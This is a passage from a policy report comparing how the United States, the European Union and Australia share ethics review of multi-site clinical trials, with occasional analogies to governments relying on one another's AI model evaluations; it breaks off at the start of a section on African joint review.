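The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the head of HHS, opposed the NIH plan in April 2015. Its *Recommendations Regarding the Draft NIH Policy* called a mandate premature. The committee noted that state laws differ on genetic privacy, the age of adulthood, and who can consent for an adult who cannot decide. Populations, cultural norms, research teams' experience, and hospitals' policies on compensating injured participants also vary. SACHRP listed qualities a single board should have, including accreditation and the ability to visit sites. Australia certifies its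 ethics committees for this role, but U.S. federal rules include no such certification.

Seven years later, the workshop found that some of these concerns were justified. Boards did not always ask for the local information they needed, and hospitals did not always supply it. A board could approve something that state law prohibited, or assume that a treatment was standard everywhere when it was unusual at one of the hospitals. The second mistake matters most in trials that compare existing treatments, because a patient's risk depends on the treatment they would otherwise have received. The rules for emergency research on patients who cannot consent require consulting the local community first, which one distant board can hardly do in 30 cities.

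Part of the difficulty is that nobody had defined local context precisely. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* notes that NIH expects sites to communicate local context, but that NIH does not specify what it includes. An earlier literature review found five possible goals of local context review, from protecting local participants to checking whether a site can carry out the study. A board that does not know which of these goals to pursue cannot easily tell whether it has enough information.

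Supporters of single review reply that hospitals still supply the local facts and that federal rules allow exceptions. StrokeNet redesigned its forms after finding that hospitals misunderstood some questions, and its board asked specialists at a children's hospital to advise on trials that included minors. Forms work better for facts such as a state's age of majority than for a community's distrust of a hospital, which local board members may know about but not think to write down. However, a local board can also miss that distrust if its members do not know the community, and the hospital can still refuse to take part in a trial under single review.

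### Are participants better protected?

NIH's stated goals included saving time and maintaining high standards of protection. SACHRP had asked for research into the advantages and disadvantages of single-board review before any mandate. It noted that the draft policy cited only one paper on cost-effectiveness, which was about a national central board rather than hospitals ceding review to one another. NIH's contractor asked for proposals for an evaluation plan in April 2018, three months after the policy took effect.

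*Evaluation Framework for the NIH Single IRB Policy* (2019), from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a group hosted by Duke University, concluded that a definitive evaluation of the policy was not feasible. There was no baseline for comparison, and many institutions had already changed their practices in anticipation of the policy. Researchers would have needed to define their measures and choose comparison groups in advance. There was also no complete list of the boards that were reviewing studies for other institutions.

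CTTI recommended that NIH build such a list, agree with the institutions on definitions and then survey them every year. The survey questions would cover all six of the policy's goals, including protection. CTTI expected the results to help institutions improve, but the survey could not have shown whether the policy itself worked. The team also found little agreement on how to measure the quality of a board's review. In 2026, after more than a decade of single-board review, Linke and colleagues still listed a detailed analysis of hospitals' approval times as future work.

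One board could protect people better than several. SACHRP acknowledged that a board which sees unexpected problems from every site can make better sense of them. If one patient at each of five hospitals has a similar stroke, five separate boards may each treat it as bad luck. StrokeNet also has a written procedure for its board to communicate directly with the independent experts who monitor a trial's safety data. But if a single board misjudges a risk, the mistake affects every hospital in the trial, and no second board is required to review the decision.

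Studies of single review have mostly measured time, cost and satisfaction. Few have measured whether participants understand consent forms better or suffer fewer avoidable injuries. Comparing single review with local review on these outcomes is difficult because nobody measured them reliably under the old system either. Governments that pool AI evaluations could avoid this problem by recording how many serious faults each institute finds on its own before the institutes start to rely on one another.

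### The FDA's proposal and Operation TrialBlazer

The FDA's September 2022 proposal would extend review by a single board to many company-funded trials. Like the existing requirements, it would cover only the American part of a trial. The public comment period closed that November, and the agency had still not issued a final rule when the idea came up again in June 2026.

On 22 June HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to attract more clinical research to the United States. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that its roadmap includes a "potential rulemaking" to require one board of record for studies at several sites. According to the trade publication HIT Consultant, the FDA wants to solve a problem in trials without federal funding, where each hospital typically reviews the same protocol itself and starting can take well over 160 days.

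HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* states that ethics approval and contract negotiations, among other requirements, can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. A single board could save only part of that time, because it does not negotiate contracts between a company and a hospital. In the nine-country stroke trial, contracts took more than twice as long as ethics review.

Formal rulemaking can take more than a year (BioCentury, *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms*, 2026). The government publishes target dates for planned rules, but agencies often miss them, sometimes by several years, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

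As of early December 2026, the FDA had not issued a final single-board rule. A company that runs a trial without federal money can ask hospitals to rely on one board, but each hospital can still insist on its own review.

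## One application for many countries in the European Union

The American single-board rules apply only within the United States. In Europe, a sponsor can file one application for a drug trial in any or all of the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under Regulation 536/2014, which began to apply in January 2022, one country's regulator leads the scientific assessment, and the others must accept its conclusion except on a few permitted grounds. Each country still assesses consent, hospitals and other local matters itself and issues its own decision.

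### The 2001 Directive and the voluntary joint procedure

The EU's first law on drug trials was Directive 2001/20/EC, which countries had to apply from May 2004. A directive sets goals that each country writes into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly and identically everywhere. Under the Directive, a sponsor needed a favourable opinion from an ethics committee and no objection from the national regulator, and each normally had up to 60 days to decide. If a trial ran at several hospitals in one country, that country had to produce a single ethics opinion for all of them, however many committees it had. American funders did not require anything similar across their research until 2018.

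The Directive did much less to coordinate review between countries. A trial in nine countries needed nine ethics opinions, and no committee had to consider what the others had concluded. Each country also implemented the Directive with its own forms, fees and rules. Two regulators could demand incompatible changes to the same protocol, and the sponsor then had to run the trial differently in each country or drop one of the countries.

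In 2012, when the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive, it reported that applications for trials had fallen by 25% between 2007 and 2011 and that the average delay before a trial could start had risen by 90%, to 152 days. The Commission was arguing for a new law, and those years included a financial crisis, so the Directive probably does not explain the whole decline.

National regulators had already tried to fix part of the problem without new legislation by offering the Voluntary Harmonisation Procedure from 2009. The nine-country stroke trial later used this joint review. A sponsor sent one dossier, one regulator led the assessment, and the others commented until the group reached a common view. The sponsor then applied in each country, where the regulator was supposed to decide quickly in line with the common view. The procedure did not include ethics committees at first,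 and only some countries added them later.

Regulators faced no consequences for missing their deadlines. In the stroke trial, national decisions typically came about three months late. The regulators had done the scientific work together, but the sponsor still had to wait for each one's decision. The 2014 Regulation made the joint assessment binding and introduced a consequence for failing to decide on time.

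### How one application moves through the system

The EU adopted the Regulation in April 2014 but could not apply it for almost eight years. The Regulation could apply only after an online portal had passed an independent audit, and building the portal took much longer than planned. The portal, called the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), opened on 31 January 2022. Sponsors could still choose the old procedure for new trials for one more year, and they had until January 2025 to move trials that were already running to the new system.

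Suppose a charity wanted to run a tuberculosis trial like TB-PRACTECAL in Estonia, Latvia and Romania. It would upload one set of documents to CTIS and propose a reporting member state, for example Latvia. The three countries would confirm the choice within six days, though Estonia or Romania could volunteer instead. If confirmed, Latvia would then check that the application was complete.

Part I of the assessment covers the questions that do not depend on the hospital or country. Latvia would examine the protocol, the evidence about the drugs, their manufacture and labelling, and whether the expected benefits justified the risks. It would have 26 days to draft its report. Estonia and Romania would then have 12 days to comment, and Latvia would have seven more to consider the comments and finish the report.

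Part II covers local matters, and each country would assess its own at the same time. Romania would read the Romanian consent forms and check the recruitment plan, payments to participants, data protection, insurance, the handling of blood and sputum samples, and the suitability of the Romanian doctors and hospitals. Estonia and Latvia would do the same for their own parts of the trial. National law would determine whether a 16-year-old could consent alone, so the answer could differ between the three countries without delaying Part I.

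Each country would then combine the two parts in a single decision to approve the trial, approve it with conditions or refuse it. That decision would cover both ethics review and the regulator's review, which previously produced separate decisions. The charity would receive three decisions, and an approval in Latvia would not allow a Romanian hospital to enrol anyone.

The time limits look like this:

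| Step | Who does it | Days without questions | Extra days if authorities ask questions or the file is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | Reporting state | 10 | 15 |
| Part I | Reporting state, with comments from the others | 45 | 31 |
| Part II, alongside Part I | Each country | 45 | 31 |
| Decision | Each country | 5 | 0 |
| Longest total | | 60 | 106 in all |

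The sponsor usually gets 12 days to answer a question about either part of the application. If it misses the deadline, the application lapses in every country if the question was about Part I, or only in the country that asked if it was about Part II. For gene and cell therapies and some other biotechnology products, the reporting state may take a further 50 days to consult experts.

If a country does not announce its decision in time, the Part I conclusion automatically becomes that country's decision, which is called tacit approval. A regulator that wants to refuse a trial the reporting state has accepted must therefore say so in time, whereas under the voluntary procedure a slow regulator could block a trial by not answering.

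### When a country may reject the shared assessment

Article 8(2) of the Regulation gives a country three grounds for disagreeing with a favourable Part I conclusion. The first is that the trial would lead to "a subject receiving an inferior treatment than in normal clinical practice" in that country. For example, if Romanian patients ordinarily received a newer tuberculosis regimen than the one in the trial's comparison group, Romania could refuse even though Latvia and Estonia had good reason to accept.

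The second ground protects certain national laws. Countries may prohibit or restrict particular types of human or animal cells, drugs that cause abortion, and narcotics, and no shared assessment can override those laws. EU members disagree deeply about embryonic stem cells, for example, and the legislators did not try to settle that disagreement.

The third ground covers participant safety and data reliability, but only if the country raised the concern during the joint review of Part I. If Romania raised no safety concern during those 12 days, it could not object on that ground after Latvia had finished. The reporting state must also consider the comments and record how it dealt with them, so a relying country has a chance to change the result before it has to accept it.

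A refusal by the reporting state is also binding. If Latvia found the trial unacceptable under Part I, that would count as the conclusion of all three countries. A sponsor might therefore look for a lenient reporting state, although comments from the other countries make this less useful. The sponsor can also withdraw the application and submit a revised one.

Part I is the closest thing to mutual recognition among the medical examples so far, but it covers more than factual questions, because deciding whether a new drug's benefits justify its risks is partly a value judgement. TB-PRACTECAL, for example, had different rules in different countries for patients who became pregnant. Such rules belong in the protocol, so under the EU system they would come under Part I. The countries would have to agree on one rule or write the differences into the protocol.

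A similar split could suit AI evaluations. One institute could test whether a model can break into computer networks, since that ability does not depend on the user's nationality. Each country could then test the model in its own languages and judge it against its own law.

### Where the ethics committees sit

The Commission's 2012 proposal did not mention ethics committees. It let each country decide which bodies would assess applications, and critics feared that some governments would reduce independent ethics review or drop it. Parliament and the member states restored the committees to the text. The final Regulation requires an ethics committee to review every trial under the national law of each country concerned, and to meet the Regulation's deadlines.

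The regulation does not specify which questions the ethics committee must answer. National law determines whether the committee reviews only Part II of the application or parts of Part I as well. The preamble calls this choice "a matter of internal organisation for each Member State". In the Netherlands, an accredited committee can assess the whole application, including the science. In Sweden, a national ethics authority advises the drug regulator. France assigns trials to regional committees by lot, so that sponsors cannot choose a friendly one.

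These differences mostly predate the Regulation. Some committees grew out of university hospitals or medical associations, and others were created by national legislation. To move them, a government would have had to change institutions that did much more than review drug trials. The EU treaties also leave the organisation of health care largely to the member states.

As a result, an Estonian official who reads a Part I report may not know how much ethical scrutiny went into it. The report includes an independent view of whether the risks are acceptable if the reporting state's ethics committee examined the protocol, but if the committee read only the consent forms, the regulator's own assessors made that judgement.

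Ethics committees can also block a trial for reasons outside the three grounds. A country must refuse a trial if an ethics committee has given a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country under national law. Where the committee's remit includes Part I, it can therefore stop a trial in its country over a scientific or ethical point that its own regulator would have had to accept. This makes the system less uniform, but it probably also made it politically possible. The local right of refusal in the COVID-19 Clinical Research Coalition's model serves a similar purpose.

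### Approvals and waiting times

In the three years from the portal's opening to the end of the transition, authorities approved 8,521 of the 8,661 applications that reached a decision, or 98.4%. The figures come from an official report summarised by the blogger rainbiochem (2025) in *The great shift in EU clinical trials*. About 1,200 more applications never reached a decision, partly because sponsors had submitted incomplete files. Counting these as failures lowers the approval rate to about 86%.

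The high approval rate may be a sign, as the blog suggests, that the new system helps well-prepared sponsors, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the assessments. Sponsors can change a protocol in response to questions or withdraw before a refusal, and committees under the old system also rejected few trials. The 140 refusals do show that countries rarely used their powers to block a trial.

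The Commission, the EMA and the Heads of Medicines Agencies (the network of national regulators) published their first report on new trial targets on 20 May 2026. From January to March, the period it covers, sponsors submitted 208 applications a month, and the median time from submission to decision was 118 days (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU makes progress toward 2030 clinical trial goals*).

At least half of the decisions therefore took longer than 106 days, the ordinary legal maximum. The 50 extra days allowed for some biotechnology products probably explain part of this. CTIS also stops the clock for about two weeks at the end of the year, which would have delayed many of the decisions made in the first quarter.

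The EU has 2030 targets for the number of multinational trials and how soon patients can join them. EMA's *New targets for clinical trials in Europe* sets the first target at 500 additional trials over five years, on top of a current average of 900. In the first quarter of 2026, authorities approved 19 more multinational trials than the historical average, according to EMA's *EU tracks progress towards 2030 clinical trial targets* (2026). Meeting the target at an even pace would take 25 additional trials a quarter, so the EU was slightly behind.

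Al-Faruque reports 58 approvals in January, 84 in February and 110 in March. The rise may partly reflect the winter pause, and three months are too few to show a trend. The EMA said preliminary data from after March showed continued improvement.

The second target is for 66% of trials to recruit a participant within 200 days of the application. In the first quarter, 40.5% did. The median time to a decision is 118 days, so half of sponsors have at most 82 days left to open the trial at a hospital and find the first patient. In the stroke trial, hospital contracts alone typically took longer than that. Sponsors can negotiate contracts while the authorities assess the application, but they may not want to pay lawyers at 20 hospitals before they know the trial can go ahead.

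### The Biotech Act proposal

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Regulation in its *European Biotech Act* (2025), a much larger bill to strengthen the biotechnology industry. The maximum time to authorise a multinational trial would fall from 106 days to 75. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* gives a limit of 47 days for trials in a single country. The proposal would also remove the extra 50 days for gene and cell therapies.

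The countries would rely more heavily on the reporting state, including on ethics. Its ethics committee would gather and consolidate the views of the other countries' committees, so sponsors would be less likely to receive overlapping or contradictory ethics questions about the same protocol. One committee can combine 10 sets of comments fairly easily when they concern unclear wording. It is harder when one committee thinks a placebo group is acceptable and another thinks it is wrong, because the disagreement would remain even if the consolidated opinion recorded it.

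Other changes would reduce repeated paperwork. A company that tests one drug in several trials could file the common documents once, in what the Commission calls a product core dossier. Trials that test a medicine together with a medical device or diagnostic test could go through one assessment. A fast procedure would cover public health emergencies.

#### The case for faster approval

The European Commission's main argument is that Europe is losing trials. Its *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026) reports that the European Economic Area's share of the world's trials fell from 18% in 2013 to 9% in 2023, while China's rose from less than 10% to nearly 30%. The EU Health Coalition's *How can Europe build a clinical trials ecosystem that delivers for patients* (2026), a joint statement by patient, medical and industry organisations, counts only commercial trials and reports a fall from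 22% to 12%. The coalition cites an estimate that this fall means about 60,000 fewer trial places for European patients.

Europe's share of clinical trials did fall, but this is weak evidence against the 2014 Regulation, because sponsors filed most of the decade's trials under the old Directive. The Regulation applied for only the last two of the ten years, and in the first of those sponsors could still choose the old procedure. Europe's share can also shrink while its number of trials stays stable, if other regions grow quickly. China's share would probably have grown whatever Europe did.

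The Commission expects its changes to bring 10% to 30% more trials to the EU. It forecasts that the additional commercial trials alone would add €3.6 billion to €10.7 billion a year to the economy, and that about 18,000 to 55,000 more people would join trials each year, more than half in non-commercial trials. The upper figures are all about three times the lower ones, so the forecasts appear to depend on the same estimate of how many trials would come. That estimate is based on a survey of companies, academics and governments, some of whom want the changes and so have a reason to be optimistic.

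A separate estimate of sponsors' direct savings is €1.5 billion to €3.1 billion a year. Sponsors can judge the cost of repeating a document better than they can predict how many trials they would move from China to the EU.

Drug companies want to go further. EFPIA's *Clinical trials swift EU reforms could make 2026 a turning point* asks for 30 days for the first review and 60 for a final decision. EFPIA would also limit authorities' questions to safety and major reasons for rejecting a trial, and it wants more harmonised Part II reviews. Limiting questions would save time, but some of the smaller questions this would exclude concern whether a patient can understand the consent form.

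#### What the ethics committees and doctors object to

On 11 May 2026, EUREC, a network of ethics committees from across Europe, issued a joint position with CPME, which represents European doctors, and CIOMS, which publishes international ethical guidelines for health research. Their joint position, *Biotech Act Proposal* (2026), welcomes the proposed act overall, including a duty to give ethics committees adequate resources and a place for them in the EU group that coordinates trials. It does not object to one committee consolidating the others' views.

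Their most serious objection is about data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets countries add their own conditions for the use of health and genetic data, such as requiring consent. The Biotech Act would stop countries from doing this for trial data and give sponsors wider freedom to reuse the data in later research. Patients would still have to consent to the trial itself, but a country that now requires separate consent for the use of their data could no longer do so.

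The three organisations warn that this could damage public trust. They also object that companies would gain broad use of the data without a matching duty to be open about it or share it with other scientists. They want the provisions completely redrafted. The Commission responds that a single legal basis for using the data would make trials easier to run across borders.

Differing consent rules do make shared datasets difficult, but the objectors are right that the proposal would impose one rule by removing stricter national ones. The FDA did something similar in 2008 when it dropped the clause that gave participants whichever protection was greater.

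The organisations' second concern is the deadlines. Academic researchers often treat patients during the day and have no regulatory department, so they may not be able to answer an authority's questions in time. Under the present Regulation, a late answer can already end an application. EUREC, CPME and CIOMS therefore ask for more time or more money for academic sponsors and small companies. They add that patient involvement, which academic trials often do well, also takes time.

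Giving academics longer to respond would be easy to write into the law, but it would complicate multinational assessments, in which several authorities work to one timetable. Funding might be the better solution. The Commission expected to sign grants worth €1.8 million in November 2026 to help national authorities support non-commercial sponsors. Shared equally among the 27 EU countries, the grants would come to about €67,000 each, roughly the cost of one employee.

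The ethics committees have the same problem. Under a 75-day limit they would have to read protocols faster, and the committee in the reporting state would take on extra work for other countries. StrokeNet found that a board reviewing for many hospitals needed a full-time liaison, even with one common language and one set of federal rules. EUREC's members would benefit from the funding the statement requests, but the request is reasonable. A committee that cannot meet the deadline may give the trial too little scrutiny, and more countries would now depend on its work.

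#### The negotiations

The Biotech Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments meet. The Commission published its fuller analysis, *European Biotech Act* (2026), on 26 May, more than five months after the proposal. In June the Council agreed its position on a companion directive, which covers genetically modified micro-organisms and organ transplants. The trial rules are in the main regulation, on which the governments had not yet agreed a position.

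Agence Europe reports that a large majority of governments wanted faster procedures and also asked for high levels of safety and data protection. Their sharpest dispute was over a longer monopoly for some drugs, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). Because the trial rules are in the same bill, an argument over drug prices could delay a change that most governments support.

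Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and chose to deal with clinical trials first. The Council of the EU (2026) scheduled detailed talks on the trial amendments for 9 and 10 July and gave governments until 17 July to propose changes. The agenda included a Commission report on FAST-EU, a pilot in which national regulators test shorter timetables for multinational trials under the existing law. The 106 days are a maximum, so regulators can already move faster if they have the staff and agree to do so.

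In Parliament, the health and environment committees share responsibility for the Act, and Adam Jarubas and Marta Temido lead the work on it. On 18 November 2026, the EU Health Coalition still called the Act "proposed" and asked governments to trust one another more, including on ethics review. The Act had not become law as of early December. Lithuania takes over the Council presidency on 1 January 2027, and the 106-day limit stays in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a replacement.

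## National Mutual Acceptance in Australia

Australia's state and territory governments run its public hospitals. Since 2013, a growing number of these governments have agreed to accept one another's ethics decisions under a scheme called National Mutual Acceptance. A committee in Melbourne can approve a study for hospitals in Perth and Sydney, and the committees there do not review it again. In the European Union, by contrast, each country still assesses consent and other local matters itself.

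An Australian ethics committee also judges a study's science. The federal drug regulator evaluates some trials of higher-risk or novel treatments, but sponsors of other trials only have to notify it, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Quality Standards for Human Research Ethics Committees (HRECs) and their Host Institutions* (2026). A Perth hospital that accepts a Melbourne committee's approval may therefore be relying on the only independent assessment of the protocol.

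### How eight governments joined

In 2007 New South Wales ordered its public hospitals to separate ethics review from governance review, in which a hospital decides whether it can and will host a study. Vajdic, Meagher and colleagues explain in *Governance approval for multisite, non-interventional research* that the separation allowed one committee to review a study for many hospitals. New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria began accepting one another's ethics reviews in October 2011, and National Mutual Acceptance replaced their arrangement in November 2013.

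The new scheme covered only clinical trials until 14 December 2015, when the governments extended it to all research on people. South Australia had joined by 2015, the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) joined in 2016 and Western Australia had joined by February 2018. All eight state and territory governments were taking part by August 2021, according to Safer Care Victoria's *National Mutual Acceptance* (2021).

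The NSW Government's *National Mutual Acceptance* (2018) sets out the terms of the memorandum of understanding that each participating government signs. Public hospitals may accept the review of a certified committee from any participating state, and each government must ensure that the hospitals' own committees do not review the study again, apart from agreed exceptions. The reviewing committee should decide within 60 calendar days, not counting time spent waiting for researchers' answers. It then oversees the study and receives the progress and safety reports. Each hospital must give its own authorisation before it starts the study.

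The ban on a second ethics review is the strongest part of the agreement. American hospitals that rely on another board may still review the study themselves, and many do. Some Australian hospitals have gone further than the agreement requires. Northern Health, a hospital service in Melbourne, for example, has no ethics committee and accepts the approvals of certified committees elsewhere.

### How a committee qualifies to review for others

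The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), a federal body that funds medical research, certifies the institutions whose ethics committees may review research for other institutions. An institution first completes NHMRC's *Self-Assessment Form*. Assessors then examine its documents and visit the site. A certificate can cover particular kinds of research, such as studies of children.

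NHMRC commissioned an evaluation of certification in 2016. *Review and Evaluation of the National Certification Scheme for Institutional Ethical Review* (Cox, 2016) drew on interviews and a survey with 134 responses. Institutions named greater trust in one another as the main benefit, and about half of those interviewed said that preparing for certification had improved their reporting, documents or management. None reported a substantial change in how its committee discussed applications and reached decisions.

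That is unsurprising, because certification mostly tested paperwork. NHMRC's *Assessment criteria for Certification of Ethical Review processes for multi-centre research* suggests written policies and procedures as evidence of how an institution sets up a committee and appoints its members. Cox suggested that assessors also attend a committee meeting. Both sponsors and committee members pointed out that certified committees could reach entirely different outcomes on the same study. A government that relied on a similar certificate for a foreign AI institute would know that the institute had proper procedures, but not whether its testers were good at elicitation.

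NHMRC has since reduced its checks, although the states still rely on its certificates. In 2020 it replaced periodic renewal with "continuous certification", under which an institution keeps its status as long as it complies with the rules. Institutions had already told Cox that they did not see how renewal could reveal whether standards had slipped. According to NHMRC's *National Certification Scheme of Institutional Processes Related to the Ethical Review*, the council lacks the resources to run the scheme as it did in the early years and considers new applicants case by case.

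### Certified committees outside the agreement

Universities and private hospitals could also be certified, but certification did not guarantee that other institutions would accept their approvals. Certified universities, private health organisations and public hospitals in states that had not yet joined the agreement told Cox that other certified institutions had refused their approvals. Institutions from states with their own established accreditation systems reported no refusals.

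Both groups held the same certificate, so the governments' signed commitment seems to explain much of the difference between them. The comparison is imperfect because public hospitals also doubted that some outside committees had the expertise to review drug and device trials. The few universities Cox interviewed had little interest in reviewing such trials.

Only 33 of Australia's 182 ethics committees belong to the National Mutual Acceptance scheme, according to the Department of Health. The scheme does not cover committees in universities, government agencies or the private sector, although a private hospital may choose to accept a participating committee's approval.

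### Studies that stay with local committees

Even the participating governments reserve some kinds of research for committees they choose themselves. The table lists the main exceptions given in Safer Care Victoria's *National Mutual Acceptance of ethical and scientific review for multi-centre human research* (2024), and adds the Northern Territory's exceptions from Menzies School of Health Research's *National Mutual Acceptance (NMA)*.

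| Type of research | Where a specified local or specialist committee must review it |
|---|---|
| Early-phase trials, including the first tests of a drug in people | ACT, New South Wales (with some exceptions for children's trials), Northern Territory, South Australia |
| Research focused on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | ACT, New South Wales, Northern Territory, South Australia, Western Australia |
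| Research on people in custody | ACT, New South Wales, Victoria |
| Research using coroners' material | ACT, Queensland, Victoria, Western Australia |

Most of these exceptions concern high risks or people whom researchers could easily exploit. The rules on Aboriginal research partly concern who has the right to decide, as well as who knows the local facts. In New South Wales, for example, a study needs approval from the ethics committee of the Aboriginal Health and Medical Research Council if Aboriginal people's experience is an explicit focus.

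States have dropped some exceptions and added others. Before joining, Tasmania planned to keep its own review of early-phase trials, research on prisoners and research on Aboriginal people, but by 2024 it accepted a suitably certified committee's review of any kind of study. New South Wales had no exception for early-phase trials in 2018 but had added one by 2024.

The Northern Territory also briefly reviews trials approved elsewhere. The chair of its committee and an administrator read the protocol, the consent plans and the information for participants, with particular attention to vulnerable people and communities. The chair then either endorses the approval or sends the trial to the full committee. This is closer to reliance than to mutual recognition, but it takes much less work than a full review of every trial.

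### What mutual acceptance did to waiting times

The best available comparison comes from Crosby, Malavisi and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials*. They used the records of a company that runs trials to analyse 150 site activations, each the opening of one trial at one site. Of these, 126 were in Australia and the rest in South Korea, Hong Kong, Taiwan and New Zealand. Ethics approval took a median of 48 days and governance approval 34, while the whole process from first contact to activation took 234.

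The median ethics approval time was 34 days at sites with mutual acceptance and 67 days at sites without it. After the researchers adjusted for trial type and other features of the review process, mutual acceptance no longer predicted a shorter review. The sites that accepted outside approvals may also have had other efficient procedures, such as sorting applications by risk, which would make mutual acceptance look more effective than it was.

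The whole start-up process took a median of 230 days with mutual acceptance and 236 without. This small difference was statistically significant before and after adjustment. However, the researchers had estimated 19 of the activation dates from the day the first patient joined, and when they excluded these dates, the adjusted result was no longer significant.

Taken at face value, a 33-day lead at ethics approval had shrunk to six days by the time the site opened. But the medians for each step need not sum to the median for the whole process, and the study did not trace which later step used up the time. It also covered only 150 of 3,401 possible activations, because the company's database lacked the necessary information for the rest. The results are therefore too weak to establish whether mutual acceptance saves time. There is firmer evidence that ethics and governance approval together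 took only about a third of the start-up time, so even an instant ethics decision would have left most of the wait.

### The cost of repeated applications

*The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* (Barnett, Campbell et al., 2016) measured what researchers spend when every site needs its own paperwork. One study surveyed nurses about hand hygiene at 50 hospitals and needed approval from 24 ethics bodies. Staff time on ethics and hospital approvals cost about A$348,000, or 38% of the budget. One committee asked for 30 paper copies of the application, more than 7,000 pages in total, although it knew another committee had already approved the study. Two hospitals regarded the same project as quality improvement and asked the researchers not to submit an ethics application.

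The team's next study, a trial of hospital cleaning at 11 hospitals, spent A$25,000, or 2% of its budget, on approvals. It had fewer sites, a research assistant dedicated to the approvals and a team that had learned from the first study. The researchers recorded their hours during this study but had estimated the earlier costs afterwards, so the earlier figure is less reliable. The 38% is probably an extreme case.

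Repeated work took 75% of the approval time in the first study and 90% in the second. Neither study was eligible for mutual acceptance, so these figures only suggest how much time the scheme might save. They also include time spent on the hospitals' own forms, which mutual acceptance would still require. In the cleaning trial, hospital approval often took longer than ethics approval.

Barnett and colleagues also explain why committees have little reason to cut this work. Asking for another document may slightly reduce a risk, or at least protect the committee from blame, while the delay burdens the researchers.

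### Delay at the step left local

Each public hospital still carries out its own governance review, also known as site-specific assessment, because, like American hospitals, it needs to know whether it can support a study. The review covers matters such as the budget, staff, data security and legal agreements, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. If a hospital begins this review only after ethics approval, it adds to the time already spent on the shared ethics review.

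Governance approval was already delaying trials in New South Wales before the national scheme began. *A case study evaluation of ethics review systems for multicentre clinical trials* reports that central ethics approval for a cancer trial at 14 sites took a median of 77 days, and governance approval then took another 60 (range 20 to 79). The single review still greatly reduced the time staff spent collecting and submitting documents.

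Hospitals' demands also vary. *Ethics and site-specific governance approvals for multi-centre, inter-sector health care research* describes another project, in which one hospital authorised the study in five days, while three hospitals in the same local network each took 44 days to approve the same form. Those three also demanded a budget, although they were not providing any money. In a second network, the lead hospital did one governance review for four sites, which suggests that hospitals under common management can share this step too.

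These cases show how long the remaining local step, governance review, can take. They do not prove that hospitals became slower after ethics review moved elsewhere, because none of them compares review times at the same hospitals before and after the change. National statistics could miss delays at slower hospitals. One official measure, defined in MACH's *National Aggregate Statistics* (2023), counts the days from the ethics committee's submission deadline to the first site's authorisation. If one hospital authorises a trial quickly and nine others take six months, this measure records only the quick one.

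The obvious remedy is for hospitals to begin governance review earlier. McGurk (2017), who directed NHMRC's clinical trials section, described a test at 16 sites in which hospitals would assess feasibility early and carry out governance review before or alongside ethics review. NHMRC paid for a liaison officer to help. A government that accepts a foreign AI evaluation could face a similar delay if it waits for the results before checking whether its own hospitals or tax office can use the model safely.

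### Why Australia is designing accreditation

In 2022 Australia was already planning to replace certification with a stricter accreditation scheme. The federal health department wants any health or medical study in the country, including those at universities and private hospitals, to need only one ethics decision. Certification alone had failed to bring in these institutions.

The department drafted quality standards in 2023 and held a public consultation on them in March and April 2025. Its report, published in July 2026, covers 105 survey responses. Of the 99 people who answered the question, 75 agreed that accreditation would increase their trust in ethics reviews, and 76 thought the standards might be difficult to put into practice. The sample was small, and 85% of those who gave a location lived in metropolitan areas. Some respondents warned that hospital committees might still doubt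 the clinical expertise of reviewers outside health care and reject their reviews.

Under the proposal, an independent body would assess committees and the institutions that run them. Committees would have to be more open about their members' expertise, check the quality of their reviews and share the findings with other committees. This goes further than certification. However, Australian Genomics and ALIGN's *Australian Genomics and the Australian Alliance for Indigenous Genomics Joint Consultation Response* (2025) objected that the draft had plenty of procedural detail but too little on how to judge the quality of a review. If the final standards keep this weakness, accreditation could repeat the main fault of the certificates it replaces.

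One example in the consultation, Britain's Shared Ethical Debate, came closer to testing judgement. Several committees review the same application and then compare their answers. A disagreement would reveal differences that can't be seen in written procedures, though it would not show which committee was right.

Some differences between ethics committees' decisions are beyond any accreditor's control. *Accreditation for Human Research Ethics Committees*, a page on the federal government's Australian Clinical Trials website, attributes variation in decisions to committees' access to scientific expertise, local policies, and state and territory laws. Better training and recruitment can address a lack of expertise, but only a state's parliament can change its laws. Researchers with a site in Victoria or Western Australia currently include an extra form on that state's law with their application,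 wherever the reviewing committee is.

The governments also plan a single online platform, the National One Stop Shop, for both ethics review and hospital authorisation. Currently, New South Wales and the ACT share one system, Victoria and Queensland share another, and South Australia and Western Australia each have their own. A common platform could reduce repeated forms and make it easier to see which hospital is holding up a study.

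The federal government announced A$13.6 million for the reforms in October 2025 and further funding in May 2026. In August 2026, it was still looking for a company to build the platform, which could take 18 months or more once the company is appointed (Australian Clinical Trials, 2026). It had also yet to appoint a partner to help design accreditation. NHMRC will keep the certification scheme running until a replacement is ready.

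## Joint review and reliance in Africa and in health emergencies

Australia's state governments run similar hospitals under similar laws, so each risks little by accepting another's ethics decision. The parties to trials in Africa are often less equal. The sponsor may be a company from a rich country, while the regulators judging its product may have few specialists and no experience with similar products. The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF) lets several countries review an application together, with help from outside experts, but each country still makes its own decision.

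The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF) in 2006 as a network of African regulators and ethics committees. A WHO survey the year before had found weak review and oversight of vaccine trials in the region (Akanmori, Mukanga and colleagues, 2018, *The Role of The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF)*). DCVMN (2018), a network of vaccine makers in developing countries, lists joint reviews of a meningitis A vaccine in 2006 and of the malaria vaccine RTS,S in 2008.

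### From request to national decision

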